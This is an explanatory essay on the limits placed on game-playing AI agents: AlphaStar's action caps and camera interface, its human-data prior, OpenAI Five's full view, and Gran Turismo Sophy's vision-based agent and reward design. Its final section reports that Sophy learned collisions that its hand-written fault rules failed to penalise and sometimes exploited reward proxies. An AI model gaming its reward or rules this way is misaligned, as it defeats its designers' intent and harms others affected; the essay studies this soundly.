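Aleksi Pietikäinen proposed a reason for the loose cap in an essay that readers of the forum LessWrong discussed in *Did AlphaStar just click faster?*. AlphaStar first learned by imitating human games, and because people constantly repeat clicks, it learned to do this too. Under a tight cap, he argued, the wasted clicks would have used up its allowed actions and left too few for it to learn from. DeepMind would then have had to raise the cap, and in battles the agent could use the extra actions for exact orders that no person could match.

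The summary at the top of the discussion reports that AlphaStar exceeded 1,000 APM for five-second periods despite a cap of 600, probably because the cap and the game count actions differently. The cap counted every order as one action, while StarCraft II counts an order with a target, such as an attack on a particular unit, as two. Fifty targeted orders in five seconds, which is 600 APM by the cap's count, would therefore appear on screen as 1,200. Korzekwa's figures for the same matches, which came from separate software, are about half as high.

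The first step of Pietikäinen's argument is well supported. DeepMind's own researchers said that agents trained on human games often repeated move orders for no purpose. They had also tried very low caps early on, and those agents did not micro at all. Pietikäinen's argument predicts this result, but so does the simpler explanation that micro takes many actions and a very low cap leaves few for it.

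Readers of the essay disagreed about the rest. One pointed out in *Did AlphaStar just click faster?* that spam clicks and fast, effective bursts are separate problems. If the agent never stopped spamming, many of its fast clicks did nothing, and its advantage was smaller than it looked. The reader granted that the objection would still hold if the agent began by spamming, needed a higher cap, and then turned the spam into useful actions while DeepMind left the cap unchanged. Korzekwa found no spam in his replays of AlphaStar's fastest combat periods, which supports part of this account but can't show why DeepMind chose the cap.

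A later experiment tests the idea that spam uses up the budget. Vinyals and colleagues had a version of AlphaStar trained only by imitating people play against itself under various caps. This agent should have had the strongest habit of spamming, so a tight cap should have hurt it most. The 2019 cap did not reduce its performance, even though it allowed fewer than half as many actions over five seconds as the earlier cap. But the 2019 cap counted only non-duplicate actions. If repeated clicks no longer used up the budget, the new rule may have solved the problem Pietikäinen described, so the experiment does not show that the problem never existed.

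Another explanation is that DeepMind based its cap on human APM, which is inflated by warm-up clicks and held-down keys. An agent that wastes few clicks can therefore take far more useful actions under the same cap than a person can. On this account, spam did loosen the cap, but by inflating the human statistics rather than through a failure in the agent's training. This explanation needs fewer assumptions than the other, because DeepMind has confirmed where its numbers came from.

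### The 2019 cap

In October 2019, DeepMind announced a new version of AlphaStar with a camera and "stronger limits" on its actions. Its monitoring layer allowed at most 22 non-duplicate actions in each five-second window, or a sustained maximum of 264 a minute.

The table converts both caps into the number of actions that an agent could take in each period.

| Period | December 2018 cap | 2019 cap |
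|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 50 | 22 |
| 15 seconds | 100 | 66 |
| 30 seconds | 160 | 132 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 264 |

The new cap is only 12 per cent lower over a full minute but 56 per cent lower over five seconds. The change therefore almost entirely affected bursts, which the critics had complained about. The true difference may be slightly smaller, because repeated actions no longer count.

The agent can still act very quickly in short bursts, because the cap does not spread the 22 actions over the five seconds. The agent may use all of them in the first second, a rate of 22 × 60 = 1,320 a minute, and then wait. This is about as fast as the game allows, since StarCraft II advances in steps of 45 milliseconds and 22 actions at one action per step take 0.99 seconds. The 2018 agent could have kept up the same pace for 50 actions, or 2.25 seconds, so the new cap shortened the bursts without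 lowering their top speed.

The cap's effect in a fight depends on the type of order. Saving one damaged unit takes two orders, one to retreat and one to return, so 22 actions in five seconds are enough to save eleven units if the agent does nothing else. Any actions it uses on its economy count toward the same cap.

On average the agent stayed well below its cap of 22 actions in five seconds. It waited an average of 370 milliseconds between looks at the game, so it could act about 162 times a minute, or 13 or 14 times in five seconds. The cap therefore mainly affected the busiest periods.

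### Measured speeds on Battle.net

The final version of AlphaStar played on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, where Vinyals and colleagues compared its speed with that of human players. They used EPM, the game's count of effective actions.

| Race | Player | Mean EPM | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | AlphaStar | 183 | 487 | 571 |
| Terran | Humans | 174 | 671 | 873 |
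| Protoss | AlphaStar | 187 | 503 | 587 |
| Protoss | Humans | 165 | 739 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | AlphaStar | 211 | 655 | 823 |
| Zerg | Humans | 205 | 1,259 | 4,166 |

AlphaStar's mean action rate is 3 to 13 per cent higher than the human mean for every race, but its peaks are much lower. Its 99.9th-percentile rate, which it exceeds only one time in a thousand, is between 52 and 73 per cent of the human figure.

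AlphaStar stayed within its cap, which works out at 264 actions a minute, even though the table gives peaks of up to 823, because StarCraft II counts actions differently. One AlphaStar action specifies the type of order, the units to carry it out and the target. A person selects the units and then gives the order. The game counts a selection as one action and a targeted order as two. Twenty-two targeted orders in five seconds would register as 528 APM, or as 792 if the game also counted a selection for each. Orders without a target count once and camera movements don't count, so the conversion depends on what the agent is doing. Vinyals and colleagues describe it as "non-trivial" and publish no formula.

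Removing redundant actions from the count is also a matter of judgement. *Actions per Minute*, an article on the esports wiki Liquipedia, discusses software that did this for the original StarCraft. Such software depends on the assumption that some commands are redundant, which implies that there is one effective way to play. Two of the programs also ignored the first 150 seconds of every game. StarCraft II has its own method, but any method needs a rule for deciding which clicks are useful.

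The human peaks call for the same caution that Korzekwa applied to APM. No one makes 4,166 separate decisions in a minute. A Zerg player can hold down a key to turn dozens of larvae into soldiers, and according to Korzekwa a suitably configured keyboard can repeat a key more than 100 times a second, or 6,000 times a minute. Each repeat may produce another unit, so the game need not discard it as redundant. This probably explains why the human maximum is so much higher for Zerg than for Terran. AlphaStar's lower peaks are therefore weaker evidence of a handicap than they seem, because the human peaks include commands that need no accuracy. A stricter test would compare only actions taken in combat, as Korzekwa attempted for the earlier agent.

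Korzekwa took a first look at the new agent in September 2019, using replays from people who believed they had played it online. The fastest peaks he saw were about 380 APM and occurred outside combat. He examined these games less thoroughly than the earlier ones, but they suggest that DeepMind had dealt with the main complaint. DeepMind also had a practical reason to do so, because opponents on Battle.net were not supposed to know they were playing a machine, and superhuman micro would have revealed it.

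### What happens when the cap changes

The most informative evidence about the cap comes from an ablation in which Vinyals and colleagues trained separate agents under different caps and measured their strength. They expressed each cap as a percentage of the one they had adopted, so 100 per cent means 22 actions in five seconds. The Elo scale gives a rating of zero to a bot that never acts. The table adds each agent's implied chance of beating the 100 per cent agent, calculated with the paper's Elo formula.

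| Cap | Actions per minute allowed | Elo | Implied chance of beating the 100% agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| 10% | 26 | 1,145 | 27% |
| 25% | 66 | 1,419 | 42% |
| 50% | 132 | 1,536 | 50% |
| 100% | 264 | 1,540 | 50% |
| 200% | 528 | 1,411 | 42% |
| No cap | Unlimited | 1,392 | 41% |

Performance rises steeply from the lowest caps and levels off between 50 and 100 per cent. The four-point gap between those two caps is within measurement error, since chance alone can move a rating by about eight points even though each rests on 11,000 games. Above 100 per cent, performance falls by 129 points when the cap is doubled and by 148 when it is removed.

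After the December matches, viewers asked how AlphaStar would play under low caps, and the poster on Team Liquid's forum wanted to see it limited to a peak of 50 APM, and then 100. An agent with a cap of 10 per cent can take about 26 actions a minute, a beginner's pace. It still finished 542 points above the game's elite bot, which implies that it would win about 80 per cent of games against that bot. Most of the difference between the elite bot and AlphaStar therefore does not come from speed. No good human players took part, so the experiment can't show whether such a slow agent would beat them.

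Vinyals and colleagues did not expect the decline above 100 per cent. They suggest that an agent with more actions may focus more on refining its micro than on learning diverse strategies. This is plausible because better micro helps immediately in almost every game, whereas a new strategy usually loses until the agent has learned to carry out every part of it. An agent that can keep winning by improving its micro is therefore less likely to persist with a new strategy. A tight cap removes the easy gains, which leaves strategy as the main way to improve. The *Footsies* experiments had a similar result with reaction delays, since the agent with no delay never learned to attack.

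But the explanation remains a guess, because Vinyals and colleagues published the agents' ratings but no measurements of how varied their strategies were. The uncapped agent may instead have needed more training. Every agent trained for the same number of steps, so if the uncapped agent acted more often, it used more steps per game and played fewer games. It also had more possible behaviours to learn. If it overtook the others after more training, that would favour this explanation over the paper's.

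The experiment was also much simpler than the training of the final agent. It used one map, one match-up (Protoss against Protoss) and 10 billion training steps, and it left out the exploiter agents that search for weaknesses in the others. Exploiters raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,824 in another ablation, so they mattered more than the cap did. With exploiters to punish a narrow strategy, an uncapped agent might have kept learning new strategies. The paper also gives a single rating for each cap, and the 11,000 test games may not show how much ratings vary between training runs with the same cap.

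The choice of opponents also matters. The agents played a fixed set of test opponents. Seventeen followed deliberately chosen strategies, such as an early rush with defensive cannons or early flying units, and the rest were weaker agents from the start of the full league's training. This set penalises an agent that plays one strategy very well but can't deal with anything else. The opponents were also all machines, which do not lose control of an army in a three-front fight as people do.

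The ablation measures strength against other agents, so it is limited evidence on whether looser caps helped AlphaStar against MaNa in December 2018. The old burst limit of 50 actions in five seconds was 227 per cent of the new one, close to the ablation's 200 per cent condition, which reduced performance. But the critics were talking about strength against people, and superhuman micro could help a great deal against a person even if it helps little against an agent that also has it.

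### The ratings of the capped agent

AlphaStar's games on Battle.net are the strongest evidence that an agent can play well under the 2019 cap. Vinyals and colleagues entered it under anonymous accounts, and Blizzard's matchmaking system chose its opponents from players who had agreed to take part. The first of the three versions they tested had only been trained to imitate people. It averaged 3,699 MMR over 30 games with each race, above 84 per cent of ranked players. The second had trained in the league for 27 days and reached the top 0.5 per cent. The researchers stopped its run while its rating was still rising, because someone had identified the accounts after 50 games.

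The final version had trained for 44 days, and it played 30 games with each race.

| AlphaStar's race | MMR | Games won | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 15 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 | 8 of 14 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 |

All three ratings were at Grandmaster level, the highest of Battle.net's seven leagues. On average, they put AlphaStar above 99.8 per cent of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server.

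The researchers did not take these figures straight from Battle.net. They had spread the final games over several accounts to save time and avoid recognition, so no single account held a full record. Instead they used Blizzard's own probability model. If the agent's true rating is *r* and an opponent's is *r*<sub>i</sub>, the agent wins with probability

Φ((*r* − *r*<sub>i</sub>) / (400√(2 + *u*² + *u*<sub>i</sub>²))),

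where *u* and *u*<sub>i</sub> measure how uncertain the two ratings are. At their minimum value of 0.1 the denominator comes to the 568 of the simpler MMR formula. The researchers multiplied together the probabilities of all 30 results and chose the rating that made the product largest. Beating strong opponents therefore counts for more, which is why the Terran and Zerg agents have different ratings although both won 18 games.

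To check the method, Vinyals and colleagues applied it to TLO's 200 most recent matches and got 6,334, close to Battle.net's own average of 6,336 for him. The result is less exact with 30 games, where the win rates imply a standard error of roughly 130 to 155 points for each race. The 440-point gap between the Protoss and Zerg agents is therefore probably real, but the 213-point gap between Terran and Zerg could easily be luck. Opponents also did not know they were playing the agent, so they could not study it for weaknesses. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings do not measure how well it would hold up against someone who played it repeatedly.

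Korzekwa guessed from the replays he saw that the new agent would not be the favourite in a rematch with TLO, and the ratings support his guess. The Protoss agent's rating was 59 points below TLO's, which implies about a 46 per cent chance of winning a game against him. Its predecessor had beaten him 5–0, though TLO was not playing his usual race. We cannot tell from this drop how much the tighter cap weakened the agent, because by then DeepMind had also restricted the camera, added two races and three maps, and trained for 44 days instead of 14, and it put no uncapped version of the new agent on Battle.net for comparison.

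## Camera limits: how much the agent may see and reach at once

The AlphaStar agents that beat TLO and MaNa in December 2018 played through StarCraft II's raw interface, which lists every visible unit on the map and its properties. The fog of war still hid areas where the agents had no units. They received everything else at once, while MaNa had to move a screen-sized view around the map to see the same information. *StarCraft II* (2017), the paper that introduced the research version of the game, calls this interface "cheating" for comparisons with people and warns that it allows far more precise actions than a mouse and keyboard do. In 2019 DeepMind gave AlphaStar a camera interface, which shows enemy units in detail only inside a movable window.

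### What the camera hides and what it costs to move

The camera window is 32 by 20 game units, which would cover 2.5 per cent of a square map 160 units across. An appendix by Vinyals and colleagues explains what the agent can see and do inside and outside the window.

| | Inside the camera | Outside the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Visible enemy units | All properties, including type and health | Owner, position and display type (for example, whether a building is only a remembered image) |
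| Cloaked enemy units | Listed, with most details hidden unless the agent has a detector | Not listed |
| The agent's own units | All properties | All properties |
| Targets for orders | Units and locations | Locations only, and not for every order (the agent can't place a building there) |

Outside the camera window, the agent knows that an enemy unit is present but not its type or how damaged it is. A person gets about the same information from the minimap, the small overview in the corner of the screen. The restriction matters most for concentrating fire on the weakest enemy, a tactic AlphaStar used against MaNa, because the agent can see enemies' health and target them only inside the window. It can therefore use the tactic in only one place at a time.

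DeepMind also counted camera movements towards the agent's cap of 22 actions in five seconds, although the game's own APM counter doesn't include them. Suppose the agent is fighting in two places. If it switches view after every order, half of its actions are camera movements and it can give only 11 orders in five seconds. If it gives five orders per visit, it can give about 18, but each fight then goes unwatched for about 1.4 seconds at a time. Vinyals and colleagues call this an "economy of attention". Human players face the same choice when they decide whether to stay with a battle or check on their base.

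DeepMind had argued earlier that its agents already divided their attention as people do, because in the December matches they "switched context" about 30 times a minute, much like MaNa and TLO. But this rate measures how often an agent moved its activity from one place to another. An agent that sees the whole map can work in one place while monitoring all the others, so it knows when to switch, while a person has to guess or wait for an alert.

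### How much strength the camera cost

Vinyals and colleagues tested the camera limit on agents trained only to imitate people, without reinforcement learning. With the limit, the agent won 87 per cent of its games against the game's elite bot, compared with 96 per cent without it.

The same paper reports that extra training on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200 MMR also raised the imitation agent's win rate against the elite bot from 87 to 96 per cent. Against this opponent, losing the full view of the map lowered the win rate by about as much as the extra training raised it.

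The elite bot is a weak opponent, though. DeepMind put it at around the level of a human in the Gold league, the third lowest of seven. An agent that beats it 96 per cent of the time has little room to improve, so the test may understate the difference against stronger players. The test also can't show how well an agent would handle the camera after practising for itself.

An experiment from January 2019 suggests that practice recovers most of the loss. DeepMind trained two agents against its league for seven days, one with the raw interface and one with a camera. The camera agent started behind but almost caught up, and both passed 7,000 MMR on DeepMind's internal leaderboard. This makes sense, because imitation only teaches an agent to predict where a person would look next, whereas reinforcement learning rewards it for looking where it helps to win.

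But the opponents in this experiment were also machines, and most had probably learned to play against agents that saw the whole map. They would have had little reason to develop attacks that work by distracting the opponent. Human players use such attacks all the time, and MaNa said after his December defeat that he relied heavily on forcing mistakes.

### The game that MaNa won

The camera prototype that MaNa played live on 24 January 2019 had trained for seven days. According to Team Liquid's report, *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), the prototype massed Stalkers, as its predecessor had in one of the December games. MaNa scouted carefully, built a large force of Immortals and won. One reader objected to the headline and suggested scoring the agents separately, 10–0 for the one with the raw interface and 0–1 for the one with the camera.

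The result fits the view that the full map had helped AlphaStar in December. Stalkers can beat Immortals only with exceptional control, and control is harder when the agent has to move a camera. But the prototype had also trained for half as long as the league that produced MaNa's December opponents, and MaNa had played five games against AlphaStar by then and knew its habits. It was also only one game, and an agent that wins four games in five would still have a one in five chance of losing it.

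The final version, trained for 44 days, reached Grandmaster level with the camera limit. TLO, who had advised DeepMind on the limits, found this AlphaStar fairer and more human to play because it "doesn't always catch everything at the same time" when attacked in several places. MaNa said the camera and the action cap made for compelling games, though he could still spot weaknesses.

### The advantages that remained

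Even with a camera, AlphaStar could see more than a person can. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021), a study of a different StarCraft agent, describes AlphaStar's camera as "merely a movable rectangle" because the agent can see all its own units at all times. A person with two armies can see the health of only the one on screen, and learns about the other from an alert or by looking at it.

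AlphaStar could also select any set of its units, wherever they were. Human players select distant units with control groups, which assign chosen units to a key in advance. One keystroke can select a whole army this way, but it can't pick out the three most damaged units from an army on the other side of the map. For AlphaStar, selecting those three units and sending them somewhere counted as one action. According to *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a later DeepMind paper on the same interface, each raw action combines up to three standard ones.

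The interface also gives exact information that people have to infer or remember, such as an enemy unit's armour upgrades, the time before a unit can attack again, and which units are hidden underneath others on the screen. Knowing exactly when an enemy can fire again helps in a close fight, and even an experienced player can only estimate it.

The agent chose target locations from a grid of 256 by 256 points covering the whole map. This made it more accurate than a person clicking on the minimap when the target was outside the camera view, but less accurate within the view, where a person can click between the grid points.

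To save a damaged Stalker, the agent needs to know the unit's health and have a place to send it, and the interface gives it both outside the camera view. The camera therefore didn't prevent AlphaStar from pulling back damaged units on three fronts at once, which viewers of the December 2018 games had complained about, and only the action cap limited this.

In *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, its 2019 announcement of the online tests, Blizzard told players that AlphaStar received no information about its opponent outside the camera and could move units only to locations within it. The agent could not have retreated units off screen under this rule. DeepMind had described the January prototype in similar terms. But the interface that Vinyals and colleagues describe shows enemy positions everywhere and allows movement orders across the whole map. Blizzard may have simplified the description for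 a general audience, or DeepMind may have changed the interface later.

Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge the advantages in unit selection and targeting, but say that the agent doesn't seem to exploit them "because of the human prior". The 2021 study also states that AlphaStar did not seem to use its ability to move units precisely off screen. If so, the habits the agent learned from people restricted its play in some of the ways an interface limit would have.

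The evidence for this is thin. Vinyals and colleagues cite TLO, a co-author of their paper, who says that AlphaStar's control is excellent but doesn't feel superhuman. He doesn't mention selecting units or giving orders off screen. The paper doesn't report how often the agent gave such orders, though anyone could count them in the replays the researchers released of all the online games.

The December 2018 agents also give reason to doubt that imitating human games keeps an agent within human limits. They too had started by imitating human games, and DeepMind gave this as one reason for their modest average speed. Yet in combat, where extra speed was rewarded, they acted faster than any professional in Korzekwa's sample. DeepMind may, however, have held the later agent closer to human play.

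### How the human prior works

Imitation is the first of several parts of the human prior. AlphaStar learned from 971,000 recorded games by players rated above 3,500 MMR, the top 22 per cent. At each step the network received the current state of the game and estimated how likely the player was to take each action, and training moved its estimates towards what the player had done. Reinforcement learning then started from this network.

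An agent that trains only to win would soon drift away from that starting point. The penalty that discourages this is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Vinyals and colleagues describe it in words, as the divergence between the supervised and current policies. Written in that order, for a game situation *s*, it is

D<sub>KL</sub>(π<sub>SL</sub> ‖ π<sub>θ</sub>) = Σ<sub>a</sub> π<sub>SL</sub>(*a* | *s*) ln [π<sub>SL</sub>(*a* | *s*) / π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *s*)],

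where π<sub>SL</sub> is the imitation policy, π<sub>θ</sub> is the policy in training, and the sum runs over all possible actions *a*. Training minimises this quantity, multiplied by a weight, together with the other terms that push the agent to win.

Suppose the imitation policy attacks 90 per cent of the time in some situation and retreats 10 per cent of the time. The penalty is zero if the agent does the same, 0.37 if it attacks and retreats equally often, and 1.76 if it attacks 10 per cent of the time and retreats 90 per cent. The penalty grows without limit as the agent's probability of doing something that people often do approaches zero.

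The penalty is smaller when the agent adds a new habit. Suppose people choose an action once in a thousand times, such as selecting a few damaged units scattered across the map. If the agent starts choosing it 30 per cent of the time and keeps its other choices in proportion, the penalty is only about 0.35. With the two policies in the opposite order, it would be about 1.46. In the order given here, the penalty is therefore better at preserving human habits than at preventing inhuman ones.

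DeepMind said it made the agent keep playing the way people do to help it explore, not to make its games fair. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries air units, it will use them badly at first and lose, so it will go back to ground units and never learn that air units can win. An agent that must keep playing the way people do will continue to build air units long enough to learn to use them.

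DeepMind also rewarded its main agents for following human strategies, with more reward the closer they came. For some training games, it took a strategy from a recorded human game. The strategy consisted of the first 20 units and buildings the player made and a list of the units, buildings, effects and upgrades present at any point in the game. DeepMind compared openings by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one list into the other. If the human built a Pylon, a Gateway, an Assimilator and a Nexus, and the agent left out only the Assimilator, the distance was one. For the whole-game list, DeepMind counted the entries on which the agent and the human differed. Each reward was active only 25 per cent of the time. The finished agent did not have to follow any particular opening when it played on Battle.net.

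DeepMind also reset each main exploiter agent to the imitation network whenever it added a copy of that agent to the league. For other exploiters, it did this a quarter of the time. The final agent therefore kept facing opponents that had just restarted training from human strategies.

### What human data added

Vinyals and colleagues tested these parts by adding them one at a time. The ratings use the same scale as the action-cap experiment, on which the elite bot scores 603. The last column gives each agent's estimated chance of beating the full version, calculated with the paper's Elo formula.

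| Use of human data | Elo | Implied chance of beating the full version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 149 | 3% |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 | 18% |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation network | 1,020 | 21% |
| The same, plus the KL penalty | 1,400 | 41% |
| The same, plus human strategies to follow | 1,540 | 50% |

Without human data, the agent scored below the 418 of the game's "very easy" bot. Starting from the imitation network helped greatly, but reinforcement learning then added only 84 points. The KL penalty, which kept the agent close to human play, added another 380, so most of the gain from further training depended on that penalty.

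The prior makes the agent stronger, while the camera makes it weaker, at least before reinforcement learning. DeepMind would therefore have had good reason to keep the prior even if nobody had complained about fairness, but its developers chose how strongly to apply the prior in order to win games, not to prevent unfair play.

The experiment provides very little evidence about whether the prior stopped AlphaStar from exploiting its interface, because an Elo rating measures only how often an agent wins. An agent that won by giving perfect orders off screen would receive the same rating as one that won equally often through better planning. The agent without human data doesn't help answer the question either, because it was too weak to exploit much. Comparing the agents rated 1,020 and 1,400 would be more useful, since they differ only in the KL penalty. If the agent without the penalty gave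 many more off-screen orders, that would support DeepMind's explanation.

The ratings may also overstate the need for human data. These runs used the same simplified set-up as the action-cap experiment, and an agent that starts from nothing may need far more training than that set-up allowed. All the test opponents had learned from human games, so the agent without human data faced styles it had never encountered in training. DeepMind still believed that an agent without prior knowledge would have had almost no chance of finding successful strategies in a game this complex.

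### OpenAI Five saw everything at once

OpenAI's Dota 2 agent, OpenAI Five, had no camera and received roughly 16,000 values at every step, covering everything its team could see. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a paper on fairness in contests between AI systems and people, gives the example that the agent could "see" the remaining health and attack value of every visible unit at any moment. OpenAI ran five copies of the network, one for each hero, and all five received almost identical information, so no copy could miss something another had noticed, as human teammates can.

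Berner and colleagues say they supplied data instead of images because they were interested in strategy rather than visual processing, and because drawing every frame of every training game would have multiplied the computing power needed. They acknowledge that the agent sees everything at once and a person can't, and that the agent's data lacked a few small pieces of information available to people. They do not believe these differences significantly biased comparisons with human players.

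Both are sensible reasons not to use images, but they don't rule out a camera limit. AlphaStar also received lists of units instead of pixels, and DeepMind still restricted what those lists contained. OpenAI could have hidden the details of heroes outside a movable window without rendering any images.

Berner and colleagues' view about bias is a judgement, which they don't support with an experiment. The camera probably matters less in Dota 2 than in StarCraft, because each player controls one hero and most of what matters happens nearby. But players also lose fights because they didn't notice an enemy approaching on the minimap or didn't check which items an opponent had bought. OpenAI Five could not make that kind of mistake. The AlphaStar results show that a restricted view can weaken an agent, but they come from a different game, so we can't use them to estimate how much it would have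 weakened OpenAI Five.

### Racing from a camera image

Sony AI had a different reason for testing a much stricter limit in racing. Its researchers wanted methods that might one day work in real cars. The original Sophy received exact data on the track ahead and the position, speed and acceleration of nearby cars, which is easy to get from a simulator but difficult to get on a real road. In *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024), Vasco, Seno and colleagues first trained an agent that used only a camera image and the car's own sensors. It beat the best human drivers in time trials, where only one car is on the track.

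Racing against other cars is harder because they block the view and can move out of it. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to races with 20 cars in Gran Turismo 7. The agent sees the view from the front of the car, reduced from 1920 by 1080 pixels to 64 by 64, with the speed display and track map switched off and the rear-view mirror covered. It also receives the car's speed, acceleration, rotation and recent steering, but no other information about the track or its opponents.

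The agent's training did use more information. It used two networks, an actor that drives and a critic that estimates how good each action is so that the actor can improve. Lee and colleagues gave the critic the exact track and opponent data but gave the actor only the image and sensors. The critic isn't needed after training, so the finished agent races without the extra data. When the critic also had to work from the image, the agent failed to finish first in most races.

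DeepMind had used the same method in StarCraft. During training, AlphaStar's value function, its critic, could see the opponent's observations as well as the agent's own. Vinyals and colleagues found that this raised the win rate in one test from 22 to 82 per cent. Developers can therefore train an agent with information that it may not see in a match.

Lee and colleagues also gave the actor a recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next, so that it could keep track of cars that had left its view. Without this memory, it could not overtake any opponents.

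The researchers tested the finished agent in four-lap races on three tracks, starting it from last place against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. They compared it with Mikail Hizal, a champion at the 2019 and 2020 Gran Turismo World Series, with another experienced player, and with a version of Sophy. The main measure was the winning margin, the distance between the agent and the best other car at the finish.

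On the Tokyo Expressway track, the vision-based agent won by a larger margin than both people and Sophy did. Lee and colleagues think this is because the image shows which way an opponent's car is pointing, while Sophy's data treats each opponent as a point with only a position, speed and acceleration. A car turned at an angle takes up more of the road, so an agent that doesn't know the angle can misjudge the gap beside it. Tokyo has tight barriers and no run-off, so a small error there has serious consequences. At Spa-Francorchamps, which is wider, the two agents performed about equally and both beat the human drivers.

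The explanation is plausible, but Lee and colleagues did not test it, for example by adding orientation to Sophy's data. If it is right, the camera image left out the exact distances and speeds that Sophy received but added useful information that Sophy's developers had not included.

For this comparison, the researchers trained a new Sophy with the original design, but only against the game's built-in drivers, instead of using the agent that had beaten champion drivers in 2021. Sony AI's later claim that the vision-based agent had outperformed "the original GT Sophy" therefore overstates the result. Neither agent raced the human players directly. Hizal drove against the same built-in cars and had three attempts on each track, while the researchers ran 500 races for each of three trained versions of their agent.

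The results at the Circuit de la Sarthe, the Le Mans track, were more mixed. The agent won by larger margins than Hizal did in most of his races there, but it spent more time in contact with other cars than he or Sophy did. This happened even though the researchers used the collision penalties from Sophy's reward and chose only versions that spent less time in collisions than Hizal did in his worst race. Most of the contact came at the first corner, where the cars are still bunched together. Lee and colleagues attribute much of it to randomness in the game, and say that Sophy avoided collisions there by using its exact data on the other cars.

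## Penalties for unsporting driving in Gran Turismo Sophy's reward

The vision-based agent's collision penalties came from the original Sophy, whose developers tried to build racing etiquette into the reward. They had to decide how heavily to penalize a collision without a reliable way to tell who had caused it.

### The eight terms of the reward

The game sent Sophy a new observation ten times a second, and the training system calculated a reward from the changes since the last one. The reward was a weighted sum of eight terms. Wurman and colleagues tuned the weights by hand and used a different set for each of the three tracks. The table gives each term before weighting. A prime marks a value from the new observation, and *v* is the car's speed in km/h.

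| Term | Value before weighting | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Course progress | +(*l*′ − *l*), or 0 while off course | *l*: distance in metres along the centre line |
| Passing | +Σ<sub>i</sub> (*d*<sub>i</sub> − *d*<sub>i</sub>′), nearby opponents only | *d*<sub>i</sub>: distance in metres to opponent *i*, positive if the opponent is ahead |
| Off course | −(*o*′ − *o*) *v*′², or −(*o*′ − *o*) *v*′ at Sarthe | *o*: total time spent off course |
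| Wall contact | −(*w*′ − *w*) *v*′² | *w*: total time spent touching a wall |
| Tyre slip (not at Sarthe) | −Σ min(*k*′, 1) *θ*′, over the four tyres | *k*: size of the tyre's slip ratio; *θ*: size of the angle between where it points and where it slides |
| Any collision | −1 if touching another car, otherwise 0 | The game's contact flag |
| Rear-end | −Σ<sub>i</sub> ‖**u**′ − **u**<sub>i</sub>′‖², over opponents the agent is touching that are ahead of it | **u**, **u**<sub>i</sub>: velocities of the agent and opponent *i* |
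| Unsporting collision (Sarthe only) | −1 if the contact fits a rule about likely fault, otherwise 0 | Contact, positions, and whether the cars are on a straight or in a curve |

The progress term is a proxy for lap time, which the agent would receive only once a lap and so learn from slowly. Fuchs, Song and colleagues had already used this proxy in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) to train an agent that was faster than the fastest of more than 50,000 human players. A car travelling at 180 km/h covers five metres between observations, so the term equals 5 at each step.

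An agent rewarded for progress has a reason to cut corners. Sophy earned no progress reward while it had three or more tyres out of bounds, and it also received the off-course penalty, which grew with the square of its speed. At Sarthe, where cars exceed 300 km/h, the squared values became too large, so the researchers based the penalty on speed itself. They doubled that penalty in the first and last chicanes, tight sequences of bends that are easy to cut, and gave no reward for passing there. In their replies to the referees, published in Nature's *Peer Review File*, the researchers acknowledge that Sophy still sometimes tried to pass in the final chicane.

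The passing term rewards the agent for closing on an opponent and then for pulling away. It applies to opponents up to 40 metres ahead and 20 metres behind, so a complete pass adds about 60 to the reward before weighting. Losing a place subtracts the same amount, so two cars that keep swapping places gain nothing from it.

Sophy's discount factor was 0.9896 per step, which halves a reward's weight every 6.6 seconds. An experienced driver may follow a rival for several laps before attacking, but a reward discounted this quickly gives an agent little reason to wait. J. Christian Gerdes, a referee who works on automated race cars, made a similar criticism of the version that raced in July 2021. Wurman and colleagues acknowledge that Sophy takes the first chance to pass on a straight, even if the rival then has room to pass it back.

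### Contact without fault

The last three terms penalize unsporting conduct. They all start from a flag that the game raises when two cars touch, which doesn't show who was to blame or whether the contact deserved a penalty. Stewards decide this afterwards from the circumstances, such as how the contact affected both cars in the moments that followed.

The any-collision penalty applied regardless of fault, but the rear-end penalty assigned fault by position. Sophy was considered at fault whenever it was touching a car ahead of it, and the penalty grew with the square of the difference in velocity. Running into a car 20 km/h slower therefore brought four times the penalty of running into one 10 km/h slower. This rule could assign fault wrongly, because Sophy received the full penalty even if the driver ahead braked without warning.

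The unsporting-collision term penalised Sophy on straights for hitting a car from behind or swiping it from the side. In curves, it penalised Sophy for any contact unless the opponent had run into it from behind, so Sophy would have lost reward even if a rival turned in on it mid-corner. Wurman and colleagues added this term only at Sarthe, where raising the any-collision penalty alone had made the agent very timid. Because the terms add up, an agent that ran into the back of a car on one of Sarthe's straights received all three penalties.

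According to Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022), the team considered training a classifier to predict who was at fault in a collision, but had too few labelled examples. It wrote rules by hand instead, drawing on the limited data and on conversations with stewards. With every variation of the rules, the agent learned ways to hit opponents that the rules didn't count. Wurman and colleagues report that the more accurately they tried to model blame, the more aggressive stewards and test drivers found the agent's driving.

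A rule that agreed with the stewards on 99 of every 100 collisions between human drivers would be good for judging people, who mostly crash by accident. But an agent in training tries enormous numbers of manoeuvres and repeats the ones that increase its reward. If one kind of nudge gains a place and escapes the rule, training will make it common, however accurate the rule is on human collisions.

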